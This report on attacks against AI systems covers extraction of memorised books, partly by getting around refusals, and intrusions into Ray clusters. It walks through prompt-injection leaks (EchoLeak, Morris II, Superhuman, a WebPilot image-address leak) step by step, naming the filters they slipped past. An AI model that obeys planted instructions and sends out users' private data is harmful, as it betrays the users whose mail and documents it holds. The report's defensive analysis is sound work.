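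In a later study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a particular book a model contains. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it's normally tiny. Even a model that assigned each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted any probability above 0.1% as successful extraction.

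Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel, starting from only its first few words.

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for a continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while the other two required an automated method of getting around their refusals. These were the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

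| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The shares count only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. They mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed on every model.

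These results matter for copyright, but they are weaker evidence of a threat to private records. The books are famous, widely copied and easy to buy, and the researchers already had the opening lines, whereas a medical note might appear in the training data only once. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 passages that LiRA had correctly identified as training data and found none that a model was likely to reproduce. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. When a model reproduces a long passage verbatim, that is strong evidence that the text was in its training data, but a text known to be in the training data may not be extractable.

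### Differential privacy

Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding a model's confidence scores greatly reduced the success of their inversion attacks, but they did not test whether an adversary could adapt to the rounding. Differential privacy's guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones.

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise during training. The guarantee limits any membership attack:

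true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an ε of 3 limits an attack's true-positive rate to about 2%, and an ε of 5 limits it to about 15%. With an ε of 8 the formula gives 298%, which is no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Real attacks may be much less successful than the formula allows, but at that setting the guarantee offers almost no protection against an attacker confidently identifying a record as training data.

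The noise also makes models less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.2 1B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model scored 0.795 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.462 after private fine-tuning with an ε of 3. Guessing would score about 0.33, since MNLI has three possible answers. Weakening the privacy guarantee to an ε of 8 raised the score only to 0.483.

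Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy throughout to avoid this gap, but acknowledges that private models remain less useful than ordinary ones. Even when all training is private, the basic guarantee covers one record at a time and weakens when the same information appears in several, so text copied across many websites gets less protection.

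### Do the ATLAS ratings still fit?

MITRE rates both Infer Training Data Membership and Invert AI Model as Feasible. Membership inference could reasonably be given the next rating, Demonstrated, because Shokri and colleagues used real commercial services. But they attacked models they had built for the purpose, so Feasible is still defensible.

The Feasible rating fits inversion well. The survey attack targeted models that other people had published, but its accurate version relied on downloaded model descriptions, and MITRE's entry covers only confidence scores from an inference API. The work by Ho and colleagues is another reason not to raise the rating.

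A bigger problem is that MITRE applies each rating to predictive, generative and agentic AI alike. Membership inference works far better on small classifiers than on language models trained on each passage only once, and the inversion evidence comes from predictive models. Separate ratings for each type would be more useful. The membership entry also includes inferring "global characteristics" of the training data, which is a different attack because it need not reveal whether any particular record was included.

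Extracting memorised text fits LLM Data Leakage rather than either entry above, because MITRE names proprietary training data as a possible source of such leaks. Invert AI Model mentions reconstructing training data, but its definition depends on confidence scores, and the book extraction attack needed only the text of the replies. LLM Data Leakage is rated Demonstrated, which matches the tests on commercial models. However, it also covers leaks from documents and accounts connected to a model, which differential privacy in training does not prevent.

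## Stealing files by intrusion and private data through AI assistants

An adversary who breaks into the computers that hold a model can copy its files without querying the model. ATLAS calls this Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025). Adversaries can also steal private data through an AI assistant that can read its user's email and documents, because text planted by an outsider can make the assistant send them out.

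### ShadowRay

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. It accepts jobs through an interface that doesn't require a password, so anyone who can connect to that interface can run any command on the cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers this a design decision and expects users to keep their clusters on a closed network, but many users left them open to the internet.

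Attackers had been breaking into these clusters since at least September 2023 when the security company Oligo Security exposed the campaign in March 2024. It found hundreds of compromised clusters. MITRE records the campaign as case study AML.CS0023, which mixes what Oligo saw with what the attackers' access would have allowed:

| Target | What investigators observed | What the attackers could have done |
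|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Programs mining cryptocurrency | Run up large bills for the owner |
| Credentials | Commands that read out password hashes (scrambled passwords), and exposed keys to cloud, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe accounts | Enter other systems, drain accounts or replace the owner's published models |
| Models and data | Companies' AI systems running on the compromised machines | Copy models, training data and whole databases |
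| A way out | Reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker run commands from elsewhere | Send any of this to the attacker's own server |

The clearest evidence of theft is in the clusters' job histories, which show the commands that read the password hashes. MITRE bases its exfiltration step on the reverse shells. Attackers could have used those to copy models out, but they also use reverse shells to install mining software. The figure of nearly $1 billion in MITRE's account is Oligo's estimate of the value of the machines that might have been compromised, not of what the attackers took.

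Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) found in *ShadowRay 2.0* that a different group exploited the same weakness in 2025 and took the login details of a company's production database. One compromised server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied the archive, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not report that they did. By then, more than 200,000 Ray servers, some of them decoys, were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign.

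Both groups made money from mining and may not have wanted the models, since mining pays immediately, while someone who steals a company's custom model has to find a use or a buyer for it. ShadowRay therefore supports the technique's Realized rating for credentials, but it is not a confirmed model theft.

### Files left open by mistake

Some owners expose their files without any attack. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, kept its source code in a password-protected repository but had configured it to let anyone register an account. In 2020 an outside researcher registered and found working credentials and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE classes this case (AML.CS0006) as an incident, although the people who got in were security researchers.

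Models are also left exposed in this way. In another case study, AML.CS0028, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured registries, which are stores of packaged software. They contained over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. About 70% of the registries also let outsiders change their contents, so an intruder could have replaced a model as well as copied it.

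### Why file size matters

The weights of a large model make a very big file, which gives the defender time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits / 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

In the 2025 Ray campaign, one reverse shell stayed open for 22 hours, long enough for anyone monitoring the system to notice it.

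The advantage depends on the owner limiting outgoing traffic. The same file takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, a speed that data centres easily reach, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. A model with a billion weights would take only 80 seconds at the original speed. Limiting the speed does not protect passwords and keys, because they are so small.

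Anthropic applied this idea in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4. One of the more than 100 security controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

### How well laboratories protect weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, described 38 ways of stealing weights and proposed five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

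In 2025, Anthropic adopted security measures under its own standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This goal is less ambitious than RAND's top two security levels. We also can't tell from a company's description of its controls whether a determined intruder would get past them.

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An intruder who controls that computer, as the attackers did with many of the Ray clusters, may be able to read them. Keeping intruders out therefore matters more than encryption. Lumelsky and Elbaz advise Ray's users to put the cluster behind a firewall and add a login in front of its job interface.

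### Theft by an insider

An employee who steals files may already have permission to read them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began taking confidential documents about three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the documents described the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train large models. The reported charges concern this infrastructure rather than any model's weights.

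In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

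The thousands of pages Ding took were a tiny amount of data compared with a large model's weights, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not have slowed him down.

### How an assistant leaks data

A language model receives as text in its context the builder's instructions, the user's request, and any emails or web pages needed for the task. It has no reliable way to tell whether an instruction came from its user or from one of those emails. Prompt injection exploits this, and is called indirect when the adversary plants the instruction in material that the model will read later.

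A leak of this kind has four steps:

1. Text written by the adversary enters the model's context.
2. The model follows the instruction in that text.
3. The model reads private data, or already has it in its context.
4. An outgoing channel carries the data to the adversary.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but an email assistant needs all three to do its job because it has to read the user's mail, some of which comes from strangers, and may have to reply.

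### Through the answer itself

The simplest channel is the text the model writes. ATLAS covers this under LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), which also covers memorised training text.

In case study AML.CS0024, researchers attacked an email assistant that stored incoming messages, looked up old ones and drafted replies. They sent it an email with an instruction telling the model to include private details in its reply, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and to copy the whole instruction into the reply as well.

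The assistant stored the email with the user's other correspondence. When it later retrieved that email while drafting another reply, the draft contained both the private details and the instruction. A recipient with a similar assistant would then store the instruction too, and the process could repeat. The researchers named this worm Morris II.

MITRE classes the case as an exercise. It shows that a worm of this kind can spread between assistants that automatically take in email, but doesn't show that one has spread between real companies. The adversary receives the leaked data only if a reply reaches an address they can read.

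### Through an image address

Chat programs often display images in a model's answers. To show one, the program requests it from the web address the model wrote, which can include extra text. If the model puts private data in that text, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server. The user may see only a broken image. ATLAS calls this LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077).

Case study AML.CS0021 describes an early example. In May 2023, the security blog Embrace the Red placed an instruction on a public web page. When a ChatGPT user asked about the page, the WebPilot plugin fetched it, which put the instruction into ChatGPT's context. ChatGPT then wrote an image address containing the user's conversation, and displaying the answer sent the conversation to the server at that address.

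MITRE does not classify similar leaks consistently. In AML.CS0020, an instruction hidden in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat coax users into giving personal details and then clicking a link that contained those details. MITRE files that step as phishing, under the tactic for gaining entry to a system. The case has no exfiltration step, so anyone counting those steps in the catalogue will miss it.

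*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack of the same name that used an image address to steal a company's confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into an image address in its answer. The employee's program automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the outsider.

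The attack had to get past three defences:

- Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The email got through because its wording looked like an ordinary request to a colleague.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, so the attack used the service to pass the request on.

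People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the message. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that criminals had used it.

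EchoLeak introduced a way to get through several defences at once and reach a company's internal files. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. That is hard to accept, because the 2023 attack also worked on a commercial product and Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen others.

A similar flaw appeared in January 2026 in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a malicious email that took effect when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant sent the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a Google Form that the attacker controlled. This worked because Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data included in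 a web address. The company issued a fix. Willison names no victims, so the case is better evidence of a repeated design mistake than of a crime.

### Through an agent's tools

For Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), an adversary can trick the model into misusing an honest tool or supply a dishonest one.

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp became malicious. Someone outside the email service Postmark had published it to let AI assistants send email through the service. It used MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard way of connecting assistants to tools. The early versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws,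 confirms the change.

The model worked correctly in this incident. It wrote the email that the user wanted and passed it to the tool, and the tool's own code stole the data. There was no prompt injection, and the same line of code would have worked in a program without any AI. The incident still fits the ATLAS entry because the data left through a tool that an agent had called, but it provides little evidence of how often adversaries trick a model into misusing a legitimate tool.

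The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi, the security company that found the code, guesses from 1,500 downloads a week that 300 organisations used the package and together sent 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. OSV published its warning nine days after the malicious version came out, which would mean 27,000 to 135,000 emails by then. Even the lower figure may be too high, since one organisation can download a package many times and not everyone updates at once. But the developer's removal of the package did not delete copies already installed, which could go on sending emails.

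Interest in stealing private data through AI assistants is growing. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including the browser agent Claude for Chrome, within ten days. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against agents.

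### Breaking the chain

Each defence interrupts a different part of the leak:

| Defence | What it interrupts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Reading private data | The assistant still needs whatever its user asks about |
| Guardrails (AML.M0020), which screen a model's inputs and outputs | Planted instructions going in, or private data coming out | New wording can get past them |
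| Blocking remote images | Automatic requests when an answer appears | Data can still leave through replies, links and tools |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Contact with the adversary's server | An approved service may store the data or pass it on |
| Human approval | An unwanted tool call | Users see only what the program shows them |
| Keeping untrusted text away from planning | An adversary's choice of tool calls | Some tasks fail, and a dishonest tool can still steal |

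Blocking all remote images is the most dependable of these defenses against LLM Response Rendering, but it keeps outside pictures out of answers. Companies tend to allow images from a list of approved sites instead. Both EchoLeak and the Superhuman flaw leaked data through an approved site, so a site belongs on the list only if none of its services will forward or store data contained in a URL. That is difficult to check for a domain as large as Google's or Microsoft's.

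Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text and telling the model never to obey commands in it. This is easy to do, but the model could still obey a planted instruction, whereas a limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on the model following a rule.

Human approval works best for rare and important actions, such as sending a file to a new address. If an agent asks about every step, people will probably start approving without reading. Approval would not have stopped the Postmark theft, because the user would have seen a normal email and the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. Users would have had a better chance of catching it by checking each new version of the tool before installing it and looking for unexpected recipients in mail logs.

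CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, limits what an agent can do through the software around the model. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the latest meeting notes, one model sees only the request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the report. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address, but it can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

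The notes could still contain a false address. To guard against this, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the report is sent, ordinary software checks these records against the owner's rules. If the recipient has no right to the report, the software can block the email or check with the user.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that includes prompt injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone also has to write and maintain its rules. For an assistant that reads a company's confidential mail, completing seven percentage points fewer tasks seems acceptable. But the guarantee covers only what the agent tells its tools to do, so the Postmark package could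 still have copied every email that CaMeL allowed it to send.
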